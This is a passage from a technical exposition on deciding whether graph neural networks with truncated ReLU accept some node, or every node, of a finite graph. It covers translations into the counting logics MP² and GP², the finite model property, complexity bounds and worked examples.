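3. Layer 3 computes TrReLU(p + q − 1), which is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

A tree with three nodes is enough to show that N4 can accept a node. If r points to s and t, then r has two out-neighbours and no in-neighbour, so p = q = 1 and N4 accepts r. N4 rejects s and t, which have no out-neighbours.

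We could make N4 accept s and t as well by giving each of them two new out-neighbours, but N4 would then reject the four new leaves. In a tree of depth ten built this way, N4 accepts 1,023 nodes and rejects the 1,024 leaves. Adding edges from the leaves back into the tree doesn't help much. Each leaf needs two out-neighbours, but only the root can take one more incoming edge, because every other node already has the one in-neighbour it is allowed.

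If N4 accepted every node of a finite graph with m nodes, at least 2m edges would leave the nodes but at most m would arrive, which is impossible. This is the earlier edge count with "in" and "out" exchanged. In an infinite graph, both totals can be infinite, so the contradiction doesn't arise. For example, N4 accepts every node of the infinite binary tree when the edges point away from the root.

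N4 can still accept almost all nodes of a finite graph. For example, m nodes can form a ring in which each node points to the next and to one extra node outside the ring. Every node in the ring has two out-neighbours and one in-neighbour, so N4 accepts it. The extra node has no out-neighbours, so N4 rejects it. With a million nodes in the ring, N4 accepts all but one of the graph's 1,000,001 nodes. A search that tries to raise the share of accepted nodes would get arbitrarily close to 100% on such graphs but never reach it.

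### Looking backwards and counting

A logic has the *finite model property* if every satisfiable formula has a finite model. A satisfiable formula with only infinite models is an *infinity axiom*. Tendera (2017) points out in *Finite Model Reasoning in Expressive Fragments of First-Order Logic* that many of the logics closest to the ones used for networks have infinity axioms. Finite satisfiability therefore needs its own decision procedures. One of these logics is the guarded two-variable fragment with counting, whose formulas use only two variables and can count nodes only along edges. Pratt-Hartmann notes in *Complexity of the Guarded Two-Variable Fragment with Counting Quantifiers* that this fragment lacks the finite model property, so deciding whether a formula has a model and deciding whether it has a finite model are different problems.

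Description logics, which are relatives of modal logic used to define categories in databases and knowledge bases, show which features are responsible. In *Finite Model Reasoning in ALCQI is ExpTime-complete*, Lutz, Sattler and Tendera start from ALC, which corresponds to basic modal logic with several kinds of edges. They consider two extensions, one that adds conditions on in-neighbours and one that adds counting. Either extension alone keeps the finite model property, even for conditions that must hold at every node.

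ALCQI has both counting and inverse roles. In ALCQI, a satisfiable condition that has to hold at only one node always has a finite model, but conditions that have to hold at every node may have only infinite models. N4 also combines the two features, since it limits the number of in-neighbours.

An example in Ibañez-García, Lutz and Schneider, in *Finite Model Reasoning in Horn Description Logics*, needs no branching. Suppose that a graph contains a green node and that all nodes obey the following rules:

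- Every green node and every blue node has a blue out-neighbour.
- Every blue node has at most one in-neighbour.
- No node is both green and blue.

From the green node, a walk can continue through blue nodes forever. It can't return to the green node, which isn't blue, or to a blue node it has already visited, because that node would then have a second in-neighbour. If there were k blue nodes, they would have to receive at least k edges from blue nodes and one from the green node, but they can receive at most k in total.

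Such examples do not affect the existence question because L is fixed. Without a fixed limit, a condition on a single node can be satisfiable only in infinite models, and *Practical Reasoning for Expressive Description Logics* gives an example in a description logic with transitive relations. A transitive relation that contains all edges of one kind also links nodes joined by longer walks of such edges, so a condition on one node can constrain every node on an infinite walk.

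Ignoring finiteness leads to mistakes in practice. Lutz and colleagues describe software that translates database diagrams into description logic and checks them for contradictions. Databases are finite, but some simple diagrams have only infinite models. The reasoning programs available at the time allowed infinite models, so they did not detect these contradictions. Similarly, an algorithm for the universal question that allowed infinite graphs would wrongly answer yes for N4.

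### How local checks add up

Finiteness can also produce consequences that no single check mentions. Ibañez-García and colleagues give an example that we can restate with colours. Suppose that every node of a graph obeys these rules:

- A red node has a green out-neighbour.
- A green node has an out-neighbour that is both red and blue.
- No node has more than one in-neighbour.

In a finite graph, every red node must also be blue, although none of the rules requires this. No green node has two in-neighbours, so different red nodes must have different green out-neighbours, and there are at least as many green nodes as red ones. For the same reason, there are at least as many red-and-blue nodes as green ones, and therefore at least as many red-and-blue nodes as red nodes. Since the red-and-blue nodes are among the red nodes and the graph is finite, every red node is also blue.

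This conclusion fails in an infinite graph. A row can start with a red node that isn't blue, continue with a green node, and then alternate forever between red-and-blue and green. A local network can check the three rules at each node, and it can also check that the node is blue if it is red. If every node of a finite graph satisfies the three rules, the extra check is redundant.

Local checks can also require a very large graph. Let n colours represent the digits of a binary number, so that each node carries a number between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1. A node passes if it has at least one out-neighbour and all its out-neighbours carry the next number, with 0 following 2ⁿ − 1. This can be checked digit by digit, because a digit changes exactly when all lower digits are 1. A node carrying 0 passes if its only edge leads to a node carrying 1. If every node has to pass, following the edges from any node eventually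 reaches all 2ⁿ numbers. With 20 colours, the smallest existence witness therefore has two nodes, while the smallest universal witness has 1,048,576.

The tiling problem that Spaan encoded on an infinite grid also has a finite version, which uses such counters. Schwarzentruber uses binary row and column numbers to describe a floor of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ cells, with one tile per cell. The floor wraps around, joining right edge to left and top to bottom. Each matching rule concerns only two adjacent cells, so anyone can check a finished floor cell by cell. But whether a given set of tiles can cover the floor depends on the whole arrangement, because each choice restricts the neighbouring cells, which restrict their own neighbours, and a conflict may appear only thousands of cells away.

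A local network can check the matching, but it can't guarantee that the graph is a floor. On a floor, going right and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then right. In an unravelling, these two walks are separate tree nodes, whether or not they end at the same node of the graph. In general, if two nodes have the same unravellings to every depth, every GNN without global readout gives the same output for both, which Schwarzentruber sets as an exercise. For example, the nodes in a directed cycle of three red nodes have the same unravellings as those in a directed cycle of six. A local network can require a cycle, as N2 does, but it can't distinguish a cycle of three from a cycle of six if all the nodes have the same colours.

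Schwarzentruber's description of the floor avoids this difficulty by also requiring any two nodes with the same row and column numbers to carry the same tile. A local network can't check this rule because the two nodes may not be connected. Pratt-Hartmann observes that such encodings of grids use unguarded quantifiers, which compare nodes whether or not an edge joins them. Guarded quantifiers with counting would be enough if the language also had a name for one particular node.

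Local networks cannot single out a node as such a name does. Pratt-Hartmann proves for the guarded logic that several separate copies of a model together form another model. The same holds for universal witnesses of local networks, because each node keeps its neighbours, so the network computes the same numbers for it. This means that a local network with one universal witness has arbitrarily large ones, and no local network can require that exactly one node of the whole graph is red. A global network can, because its readout counts the red nodes. This ability to compare distant parts of a graph makes it possible to encode arbitrary calculations in a global network.

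## How can a computer decide whether some node is ever accepted?

Unravelling shows that every satisfiable local network with L layers accepts the root of some tree of depth at most L. These trees can be arbitrarily wide, so there are infinitely many to try. For bounded activation functions, Benedikt and colleagues avoid this problem by translating the network into a formula of a logic that already had a decision procedure, which proves that an algorithm exists. For truncated ReLU, they also give a direct search for the tree, which needs much less memory.

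### Finitely many values in each layer

The *spectrum* of a layer is the set of all lists of numbers that any node in any graph can have after that layer. Every spectrum is finite for truncated ReLU with rational weights, by the earlier grid argument. Benedikt and colleagues prove the same for every *eventually constant* activation function, one that is constant below some threshold and constant above another, provided it maps rational numbers to rational numbers. A piecewise linear approximation of the S-shaped sigmoid function is an example.

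A finite set of possible outputs can still be very large. If a one-layer network gives each red out-neighbour the weight 1/k, its outputs are 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, which makes k + 1 values. Writing down k = 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits, so a network with a very short description can have more possible outputs than any computer could list.

The earlier network with weights √2 and −1 shows why the weights must be rational. A node with one red out-neighbour and one red in-neighbour gets the value 0.414…, and a node with three red out-neighbours and four red in-neighbours gets 0.243…. Infinitely many such pairs of counts give values strictly between 0 and 1, and these values are all different, so the network's spectrum is infinite.

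The argument also needs inputs that are 0 or 1. If nodes could start with arbitrary fractions, infinitely many values would be possible before the first layer. Sälzer uses the digits of such fractions to store the memory contents of a computing machine. This makes the existence question NEXP-hard for local networks with truncated ReLU, even on graphs where no node has more than three neighbours.

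The grid may contain values that never occur. For example, suppose the output is TrReLU(R/2 + B/3), where R and B are the numbers of red and blue out-neighbours. The common denominator is 6, so 1/6 is on the grid, but no node gets this value because R/2 + B/3 = (3R + 2B)/6 and 3R + 2B is never 1. Finding which grid values do occur is the difficult part, and it matters because a network is satisfiable exactly when some list in its last spectrum starts with a number of at least 1/2. Global networks with truncated ReLU also have finite spectra, but no algorithm can decide satisfiability for those that sum along edges in both directions.

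### A logic that compares counts

The formulas that describe these networks have to compare numbers of neighbours. A *Presburger quantifier* is a condition of the form

$$\lambda_1\cdot\#_y[\varepsilon_1(x,y)\wedge\varphi_1(y)]+\dots+\lambda_k\cdot\#_y[\varepsilon_k(x,y)\wedge\varphi_k(y)]\;\ge\;\delta$$

Here x is the node under test, and #_y[…] is the number of nodes y that satisfy the condition in brackets. The coefficients λ and the bound δ are integers. Each *guard* ε restricts y to the out-neighbours of x or to its in-neighbours, or leaves y unrestricted. Other comparisons, such as "equal to" or "less than", can be expressed by combining conditions that use ≥. The name comes from Presburger arithmetic, the theory of integers with addition but no multiplication of one unknown by another.

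For instance, "at least twice as many red as blue out-neighbours" becomes

$$\#_y[x\to y\wedge \mathrm{red}(y)]-2\cdot\#_y[x\to y\wedge \mathrm{blue}(y)]\ge 0.$$

Benedikt and colleagues define a modal logic, MP², whose formulas are built from colours, "not", "and" and Presburger quantifiers. The conditions φ inside a quantifier are themselves formulas, so quantifiers can be nested. The modal operator ◇ψ is the special case that requires at least one out-neighbour to satisfy ψ. The restrictions on formulas correspond to those on networks. A formula is local if every guard requires an edge, and outgoing-only if no guard refers to in-neighbours.

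### From a network to a formula

To translate a network, Benedikt and colleagues write one formula for each layer and each list of numbers on that layer's grid. The formula holds at exactly the nodes that have this list after this layer. Let N5 be the following network with two layers:

- Layer 1 computes TrReLU(R/6), where R is the number of red out-neighbours.
- Layer 2 adds up the layer-1 outputs of all out-neighbours and applies truncated ReLU.

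In layer 1, the value is j/6, for j from 1 to 5, exactly when R = j. It is 0 when R is at most 0, and 1 when R is at least 6. The formulas for these two extreme values need inequalities because truncation maps many totals to the same output.

For layer 2, let n_j be the number of out-neighbours with the layer-1 value j/6. Their outputs add up to (n₁ + 2n₂ + … + 6n₆)/6, so N5 accepts a node exactly when

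$$n_1+2n_2+3n_3+4n_4+5n_5+6n_6\ge 3.$$

This is a Presburger quantifier, because each n_j counts the out-neighbours that satisfy one of the formulas for layer 1. If a node has three out-neighbours, and each of them has one red out-neighbour, then n₁ = 3 and N5 accepts the node.

N5 doesn't use a node's previous numbers. If a network does use them, the formula becomes an "or" with one case for each list that the node might have had after the previous layer. Within a case, the node's own contribution is a constant, so only the neighbour counts are unknown. The final formula joins the cases for all lists whose first number is at least 1/2.

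### From a formula to a network

The opposite translation extends the recipe of Barceló and colleagues, in which one number stands for each part of a formula. "Not" and "and" keep their rules, and a Presburger quantifier with weighted sum w and bound δ becomes

$$\mathrm{TrReLU}(w-\delta+1).$$

All coefficients are whole numbers and each part of the formula has the value 0 or 1, so w is a whole number too. If w ≥ δ, the expression in brackets is at least 1 and the output is 1. Otherwise w is at most δ − 1, the expression is at most 0, and the output is 0.

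Take the formula "x is not red and has at least twice as many red as blue out-neighbours". Write r for the node's own redness, and R and B for its numbers of red and blue out-neighbours. Two layers compute the answer:

1. Layer 1 computes a = TrReLU(1 − r) and c = TrReLU(R − 2B + 1).
2. Layer 2 computes TrReLU(a + c − 1).

If a non-red node has three red out-neighbours and one blue out-neighbour, then c = TrReLU(2) = 1, so the network accepts. Adding a second blue out-neighbour changes c to TrReLU(0) = 0, and the network rejects. The general construction uses a separate layer for each part of the formula and carries finished values forward. This requires more layers but still takes only polynomial time.

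Together, the two translations show that local MP² formulas and local networks with eventually constant activations express the same tests. Replacing truncated ReLU with another eventually constant function therefore adds no tests. Fractional weights add none either, because the network built from a formula has only whole-number weights. For example, TrReLU(R/6) and TrReLU(R − 2) both accept exactly the nodes with at least three red out-neighbours.

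### What the translation proves, and what it costs

Local MP² is part of the larger logic GP². In 2021, Bednarczyk and co-authors proved that an algorithm can decide whether a GP² sentence is true in some finite graph. To find out whether a formula ψ can hold at some node, Benedikt and colleagues add a new colour as a marker and check whether some finite graph has a marked node that satisfies ψ. So the existence question is decidable for every local network whose activation functions are computable and eventually constant.

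This method works poorly in practice because the formula can be exponentially longer than the network. The formula needs a part for each grid value, and the network with weight 1/10³⁰ has 10³⁰ + 1 such values. The grid also becomes finer with each layer, because the denominators multiply. The known procedures for GP² take exponential time, so running one on an exponentially long formula would take doubly exponential time.

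### Three children instead of two million

For truncated ReLU, Benedikt and colleagues work directly with the tree instead of the formula. A node's history is the list of its numbers before the first layer and after each layer. A node at depth ℓ can influence the root only through its numbers up to layer L − ℓ, so only this part of its history matters.

There may be many histories, but each is short. Suppose a network has two layers with ten numbers each, and the weights in each layer have the common denominator 6. After layer 1, each number is one of the 7 multiples of 1/6 from 0 to 1. After layer 2, each is one of the 37 multiples of 1/36 in the same range. This gives about 10²⁴ combinations for each choice of colours, but each combination can be written with 30 digits. In general, the number of histories is at most exponential in the size of the network, and each has polynomially many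 digits.

Children with the same history and the same edge direction make the same contribution to their parent in every layer, so to compute the parent's numbers we only need to know how many children of each type it has. Suppose a layer computes TrReLU((R − B)/6) and a node has R = 1,000,000 red out-neighbours and B = 999,997 blue ones. The node gets 3/6. Any other solution of R − B = 3 in non-negative whole numbers gives the same result, so we can delete almost two million children and keep three red ones.

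With several layers, one set of counts has to produce the right numbers in all of them. For a tree node v, let z_h be the unknown number of children with history h. To keep the notation short, suppose that the network is outgoing-only. Each layer t then gives the total

$$C_t\,x_{t-1}(v)+A^{\mathrm{out}}_t\sum_h z_h\,h[t-1]+b_t,$$

where h[t−1] is the part of the history for layer t − 1. An entry of this total must equal the corresponding entry of x_t(v) if that lies strictly between 0 and 1. It must be at least 1 if the entry of x_t(v) is 1, and at most 0 if the entry is 0. If the network also sums over in-neighbours, there is a second set of unknowns for children whose edges point to v, and the parent makes a fixed contribution. Benedikt and colleagues call this the *characteristic system* of v. It has at most one constraint for each number that the network computes at a node, but possibly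 exponentially many unknowns.

A known result about such systems limits the solutions that have to be considered. If a system has t constraints, whole-number coefficients of absolute value at most M, and a solution in non-negative whole numbers, then it has one in which

- at most c₁·t·log(c₂·t·M) unknowns differ from 0, and
- no unknown exceeds c₁·t·(tM)^(c₂t),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that don't depend on the system. Here M can be exponential in the size of the network, but its logarithm is polynomial. So polynomially many types of children suffice, and although there may be exponentially many children of one type, their number has only polynomially many digits.

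Schwarzentruber gives a proof, due to Eisenbrand and Shmonin, of why few types are enough:

1. Multiply out the denominators, so that each type of child contributes a list of t whole numbers between −M and M, one for each constraint. Suppose that N types occur.
2. There are 2ᴺ sets of types. Adding up the lists in a set gives t numbers between −NM and NM, so there are at most (2NM + 1)ᵗ different results.
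3. If 2ᴺ is larger than that, two different sets have the same sum. Remove the types they share, which leaves two sets P and Q with no type in common and equal sums. At least one of them is non-empty, so let it be P.
4. Replace one child of each type in P with one child of each type in Q. All totals stay the same. Repeat this until some type in P has run out.

The number of types has now fallen by at least one, and no new type has appeared. The procedure can continue until at most 2t·log₂(4tM) types remain. With ten constraints and coefficients up to 1,000, this bound is 305.

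To shrink a whole tree, we start with the deepest node that has too many children. We keep one child of each type that the small solution uses, copy its subtree as often as required, and delete the other children. The node's relevant numbers stay the same, so nothing changes further up. We then repeat this step for the next node until the whole tree satisfies the bounds.

### Searching one branch at a time

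The resulting tree can still have exponentially many nodes, too many to store at once. The algorithm therefore never writes down the whole tree:

1. Guess a history for the root from the grid, with a final first number of at least 1/2.
2. For the current node, guess its colours, a limited number of child histories for each edge direction, and a count for each history.
3. Take one of these child histories and use the same procedure to check that a subtree can produce it. This check also uses the current node's history, because parent and child are neighbours. Erase the working and go on to the next child history.
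4. Compute the current node's numbers from its colours, its parent and the guessed children. Fail if they differ from the guessed history.

The procedure stops at depth L, because there only a node's colours matter and any combination of colours is possible. It needs only one check for all children of the same type, because they can be copies of a single subtree.

For N1, which accepts a non-red node with at least one red out-neighbour, a successful run is short. The algorithm guesses a root with r = 0, s = 1 after layer 1, and final output 1. It then guesses a single out-neighbour that is red and has s = 0. The check of this child succeeds with no further children. At the root, one red out-neighbour gives s = TrReLU(1) = 1, and layer 2 gives TrReLU(1 − 0) = 1, as guessed. If the algorithm guesses a red root with output 1, step 4 always fails, because s − r is at most 0.

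Like the earlier procedure for modal logic, this one stores only one path of the tree at a time. Here the path has at most L + 1 levels, each of polynomial size. The procedure answers yes if some sequence of guesses succeeds. By Savitch's theorem, a systematic search can replace the guessing, using at most about the square of the memory. So the existence question for local networks with truncated ReLU is in PSPACE, and Benedikt and colleagues prove the same for undirected graphs.

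The running time depends on the number of layers. If each node has up to 20 child histories to check, a three-layer network needs at most 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 checks for one sequence of guesses, but a thirty-layer network may need more than 10³⁹. For a fixed number of layers, the number of checks is polynomial, and the problem is in NP.

### Why polynomial memory is the right measure

To show that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, Benedikt and colleagues translate ALC, the description logic that corresponds to basic modal logic, into local MP² and from there into networks. The translation requires only one kind of edge. "Some out-neighbour satisfies C" becomes "at least 1 out-neighbour satisfies C", and "all out-neighbours satisfy C" becomes "exactly 0 out-neighbours don't satisfy C". The resulting networks are outgoing-only, so the existence question is PSPACE-complete for both local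 families.

Schwarzentruber traces the hardness of modal logic to the problem of deciding statements such as "there is a truth value for p such that, for every truth value of q, p or not-q holds". This statement is true, because we can choose "true" for p. It would be false if the final condition were "p and q have the same value", because q can always take the opposite value. Deciding such statements, with any number of alternating quantifiers, is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

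A modal formula can express this example by requiring the following, with p and q as colours:

- The root has an out-neighbour with p and one without p.
- Each out-neighbour of the root has an out-neighbour with q and one without q.
- Each out-neighbour of the root passes its own value for p on to its out-neighbours.
- Some out-neighbour of the root has only out-neighbours that satisfy "p or not-q".

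The formula is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. With 40 variables instead of two, the same construction requires a different node for each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations (over a trillion), although the formula's length grows only polynomially. Witnesses for the existence question can therefore be exponentially large.

### Hardness with only two layers

Fixing the number of layers brings the problem down to NP, but not necessarily to polynomial time. Benedikt and colleagues show this with 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three *literals*, which are variables or negated variables. The task is to find truth values that make every clause true.

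The network has one colour for each variable. Layer 1 has one number for each clause, the truncated sum of the values of its three literals, where a negated variable x has the value 1 − x. With m clauses, layer 2 computes TrReLU(sum of the clause numbers − m + 1). Take the formula

$$(x_1\vee x_2\vee\neg x_3)\wedge(\neg x_1\vee\neg x_2\vee\neg x_3).$$

The literals of the first clause sum to x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + 1, and those of the second sum to 3 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃. With m = 2, layer 2 subtracts 1.

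| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Literal sums | After layer 1 | Total in layer 2 | Output | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The values are correct for any number of clauses. A literal sum is the number of true literals in a clause, from 0 to 3, and truncation turns it into 1 if any literal is true and 0 otherwise. If all m clauses are true, the total in layer 2 is m − m + 1 = 1. If at least one is false, the total is at most 0. Layer 1 needs the truncation because, with ReLU and the same weights, the third row would give 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the extra true literal in the second clause would make up for the false first clause.

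This network never sums over neighbours, so if it accepts a node in any graph, it also accepts some single node without edges. The problem is hard only because there are so many colour combinations that the node might have.

With one layer, the existence question is easy. The computer gives the node exactly those colours that have a positive weight for the first output. If some neighbour weight for that output is positive, it adds enough neighbours of the corresponding colour to bring the total up to 1/2. If no neighbour weight is positive, it leaves the node without neighbours, which makes the total as large as possible. The question becomes NP-complete with two layers.

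### An independent result for whole-number weights

Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks*, independently proved PSPACE-completeness for a smaller class of networks. Their networks are local, use only outgoing edges, and have truncated ReLU activations and whole-number weights. Benedikt and colleagues also allow fractional weights and sums over in-neighbours.

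With whole-number weights, every number after every layer is exactly 0 or 1, so the translation into logic needs only one formula for each number the network computes. With fractional weights, a number can require a separate formula for each of exponentially many values. The translation for whole-number weights takes polynomial time, but it has to store repeated parts of the formula once and share them.

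The logic, K#, contains inequalities between sums of two kinds of terms. The term #φ is the number of out-neighbours that satisfy φ, and 1_φ is 1 if the node itself satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. N1 becomes "1_s − 1_red ≥ 1", where s stands for "#red ≥ 1". MP² has no 1_φ terms. Schwarzentruber notes that the two logics have the same expressive power but that formulas may be longer without these terms.

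Nunn and colleagues decide satisfiability for K# by simplifying the formula in three steps:

1. Introduce a new colour for each shared part, together with a condition that keeps the colour and the part equivalent at every relevant node. The formula can then be written out without sharing and remains of polynomial length.
2. Replace each term 1_φ with a count of out-neighbours that have another new colour. A further condition requires exactly one such out-neighbour if φ holds and none otherwise.
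3. Apply an existing polynomial-memory algorithm by Demri and Lugiez for a modal logic that contains the remaining formulas.

Schwarzentruber's direct algorithm for K# has to handle a problem that doesn't arise in basic modal logic. Suppose a node must have exactly two red out-neighbours, no out-neighbours that aren't red, and three blue ones. Each condition can be met separately, but they can't all be met together, because the first two allow only two out-neighbours in total. The algorithm therefore counts out-neighbours by combination, such as "red and blue" or "red but not blue". There are exponentially many combinations, but the argument about types of children shows that only polynomially many need to occur.

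Nunn and colleagues use the logic to compare a network with a specification. In their example, a social network should recommend a user if there is a musician among the user's friends and tuba players make up no more than a third of those friends, and it should recommend nobody else. In K#, this is

$$(\#\mathrm{musician}\ge 1)\wedge(\#\mathrm{friend}\ge 3\cdot\#\mathrm{tuba}),$$

where #friend is the number of all out-neighbours. One can then ask whether the network accepts exactly the users who meet the condition, whether all accepted users meet it, whether the network accepts all users who meet it, or whether it accepts at least one of them. All four problems are PSPACE-complete. The second is a safety requirement like the earlier one about red nodes, and it holds exactly when the network's formula, joined to the negation of the specification, is unsatisfiable.

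One worked example in the paper has one layer too few. It translates "not (p, or three times the number of q-out-neighbours is at least 8)" into a network with two layers, but three are needed to evaluate first the count, then the "or", and then the negation. Take a node without p that has three q-out-neighbours. Since 3 · 3 = 9 is at least 8, the formula is false, but the printed network outputs 1 after two layers. Applying the same layer a third time gives the correct output, 0. The general theorem is unaffected, because its construction provides a layer for every part of the formula.

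Schwarzentruber lists as an open question whether some convenient logic allows a translation for fractional weights without the exponential growth. The algorithm of Benedikt and colleagues doesn't need such a translation, because it guesses individual values from the grid instead of listing them all.

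## How can it decide whether some graph is accepted at every node, and at what cost?

The search for a tree works because the network only has to accept the root. Universal satisfiability requires it to accept every node, so Benedikt and colleagues return to the translation into logic. Every local network N with eventually constant activation functions has a formula ψ(x) of local MP² that holds at exactly the nodes N accepts. N is therefore universally satisfiable exactly when some finite graph satisfies "for every x, ψ(x)".

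Local MP² has no such sentence. Its quantifiers count only neighbours, so the truth of a formula at a node depends only on the part of the graph connected to that node. Suppose a graph consists of one red node with an edge to itself, and we add a second node without any edges. N2, which accepts the nodes with at least one red out-neighbour, accepts every node in the first graph but rejects the new node in the second. Every local formula has the same truth value at the red node in both graphs, so no local formula can express that N2 accepts every node.

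### A logic with "for every node"

The logic GP² (the guarded two-variable fragment with Presburger quantifiers) does contain the sentence. Its formulas use two variables, x and y, and start from statements such as red(x), x→y and x = y. Besides "not" and "and", there are three kinds of quantifiers:

1. "Every x with ε(x) satisfies φ(x)" and "some x with ε(x) satisfies φ(x)", where ε(x) is either a colour or the condition x = x.
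2. The same two quantifiers restricted to the out-neighbours or in-neighbours of the other variable's node. Here φ may mention both variables.
3. Presburger quantifiers in which each term counts only out-neighbours or only in-neighbours. Again, the conditions may mention both variables.

Every node satisfies x = x, so the first kind includes "for every node". A GP² sentence can therefore impose a condition on every node, but it can relate two different nodes only if an edge joins them.

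GP² can also express properties that no local network can test, for example that every node has an out-neighbour that points back to it. This is true in a graph of two red nodes that point to each other, and false in a directed cycle of three red nodes. Every node in both graphs has one out-neighbour and one in-neighbour, both red, so a local network computes the same numbers at all of them.

Benedikt and colleagues use GP² to prove that the universal question is decidable for all local networks with computable, eventually constant activation functions. The algorithm has three steps:

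1. Compute the formula ψ(x) from the network N.
2. Form the GP² sentence ∀x (x = x → ψ(x)).
3. Use an algorithm for GP² to decide whether some finite graph makes the sentence true.

If N accepts every node of a finite graph, then ψ holds at every node, so the sentence is true in that graph. Conversely, if the sentence is true in a finite graph, then N accepts every node of it. For N1, which accepts non-red nodes with a red out-neighbour, the sentence is

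$$\forall x\,\big(x=x\;\to\;\neg\mathrm{red}(x)\wedge \#_y[x\to y\wedge \mathrm{red}(y)]\ge 1\big).$$

No graph satisfies it, because the red out-neighbour would itself have to be non-red.

Step 3 needs an algorithm for finite graphs. The sentence for N4, which requires every node to have at least two out-neighbours and at most one in-neighbour, is true in an infinite binary tree but in no finite graph. Lu and Tan's EXP bound is for satisfiability with infinite models allowed, so it doesn't settle the finite case. An algorithm for finite graphs had existed since 2021, but the best upper bound was 3NEXP, which allows certificates of triply exponential length. In *Analysis of Logics with Arithmetic*, Benedikt, Lu and Tan lowered the upper bound to EXP, which matches the known lower bound.

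### Counting edges from both ends

Their procedure doesn't look for a graph directly. It sets up equations for the numbers of edges that a suitable graph would have. Let N6 be a network that accepts

- a red node that isn't blue, if it has exactly three blue out-neighbours, and
- a blue node that isn't red, if it has exactly two red in-neighbours.

Suppose N6 accepts every node of a graph with r red and b blue nodes. Counting the edges from red to blue nodes by where they start gives 3r, and by where they end gives 2b, so 3r = 2b. The smallest solution in positive whole numbers is r = 2 and b = 3. A graph with these numbers exists, in which both red nodes point to all three blue nodes.

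For an arbitrary GP² sentence, the procedure works as follows:

1. Introduce new colours for parts of the sentence until every requirement concerns the colours of one node, the two ends of one edge, or the neighbour counts of a node with a certain colour.
2. Sort the possible nodes into *types*. A node's type consists of its colours and whether it has an edge to itself.
3. For each type, write down a linear system whose solutions are the permitted neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood states how many neighbours of each type the node has, and in which direction the edges run.
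4. Introduce an unknown for the total number of connections of each kind between each pair of types. Require the totals for each type to be a sum of permitted neighbourhoods, one for each node of that type.
5. Require each total to be the same when counted from either end, and at least one total to be positive.

If some type permits a node with no neighbours, a single node of that type is a model, so the procedure needs step 5 only when no such type exists.

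Every finite model gives a solution. To turn a solution back into a graph, we split the totals into permitted neighbourhoods, create a node for each, and give each node a loose end for every neighbour it needs. The totals agree from both sides, so we can join the loose ends in pairs, but this may connect the same two nodes more than once, and a graph cannot have repeated edges.

With N6, for example, we might join the first red node to the first blue node twice and to the second blue node once, and then join the second red node to the second blue node once and to the third twice. To remove the double edges, Benedikt and colleagues copy the whole graph and swap the ends of some edges. One of the two edges from the first red node to the first blue node now ends at the copy of that blue node, and the corresponding edge in the copy ends at the original. They do the same with the other double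 edge. Every node still has the right number of neighbours of each type, and the result is a proper graph with four red and six blue nodes. If three or more edges join the same two nodes, they make further copies.

For N4, the equations reproduce the earlier edge count, so they have no solution and the algorithm correctly answers no.

### Why fractions are enough

In step 4, the number of nodes is unknown, so there are infinitely many sums of neighbourhoods to consider. Suppose a type requires exactly three more red out-neighbours than blue ones. The permitted neighbourhoods are 3 red and 0 blue, 4 red and 1 blue, 5 red and 2 blue, and so on. Each is (3, 0) plus some number of red-blue pairs, which leave the difference unchanged. For k nodes of this type with j such pairs altogether, the totals are 3k + j red and j blue. The only other restriction is that j must be 0 if k is 0, because every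 pair belongs to a node.

Benedikt and colleagues prove that every type has a similar description, although there may be far more basic neighbourhoods than in this example. They describe the sums by a system of linear equations of at most exponential size, without listing each neighbourhood.

The restriction "if k = 0, then j = 0" is not a linear inequality, so it is replaced with j ≤ M·k. The number M is computed from the sentence and is large enough that the new system has a solution whenever the old one does. Every condition then compares a weighted sum of unknowns with 0, so multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution.

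The procedure can therefore search for fractions instead of whole numbers. For N6, the equation 3r = 2b has the solution r = 1 and b = 3/2, and doubling it gives r = 2 and b = 3. Solving a linear system in whole numbers is NP-hard in general, but solving it in fractions takes polynomial time in the size of the system. The system here is exponentially larger than the sentence, so the whole procedure takes exponential time.

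The number of unknowns is a serious obstacle in practice. With ten colours and one kind of edge, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 types, and two nodes can be connected in three ways (forwards, backwards or both). This gives about 12.6 million unknown totals, not counting the unknowns needed to describe neighbourhood sums. With twenty colours, there are about 13 trillion.

### Replacing "for every" with one readout

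The two extra layers introduced earlier for global networks also turn the universal question for a local network into an existence question, without using logic. The first layer marks each rejected node with z = 1. The second outputs 1 at every node if the sum of z over the graph is 0, and 0 at every node otherwise. Only the second layer contains a global readout, so the extra quantifier requires one readout.

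On the graph a→b→c in which only c is red, applying the construction to N1 gives the following numbers.

| Node | Output of N1 | z | Sum of z over the graph | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The new network rejects b even though N1 accepts it, because N1 rejects the other two nodes. Since N1 rejects at least one node of every graph, the sum is never 0, and the new network is unsatisfiable. If we build the new network from N2 instead and run it on a single red node with an edge to itself, the sum is 0 and the final output is 1.

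Schwarzentruber applies the same idea in logic. An operator that counts nodes in the whole graph can express "φ holds at every node" by requiring that the number of nodes where φ fails be 0.

The construction alone does not give an algorithm. The polynomial-memory search for trees no longer works for the new network, because deleting a distant node can change the sum and therefore the answer. GP² can still describe what the new network accepts, but only because the readout just checks whether a count is 0.

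### Readouts that compare larger counts

A readout in the last layer can also test whether the graph has exactly two red nodes, or more red nodes than blue ones. Benedikt and colleagues call such conditions *global cardinality constraints*. GP² cannot express them in general, and their paper leaves open whether adding these constraints would keep GP² decidable.

One difficulty is that their procedure builds a graph by making copies, which changes the number of nodes. They illustrate this with a sentence that we can restate in colours:

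- Every node is either red or blue, but not both.
- Every red node has as many red out-neighbours as blue ones.
- Every blue node has exactly one red in-neighbour.

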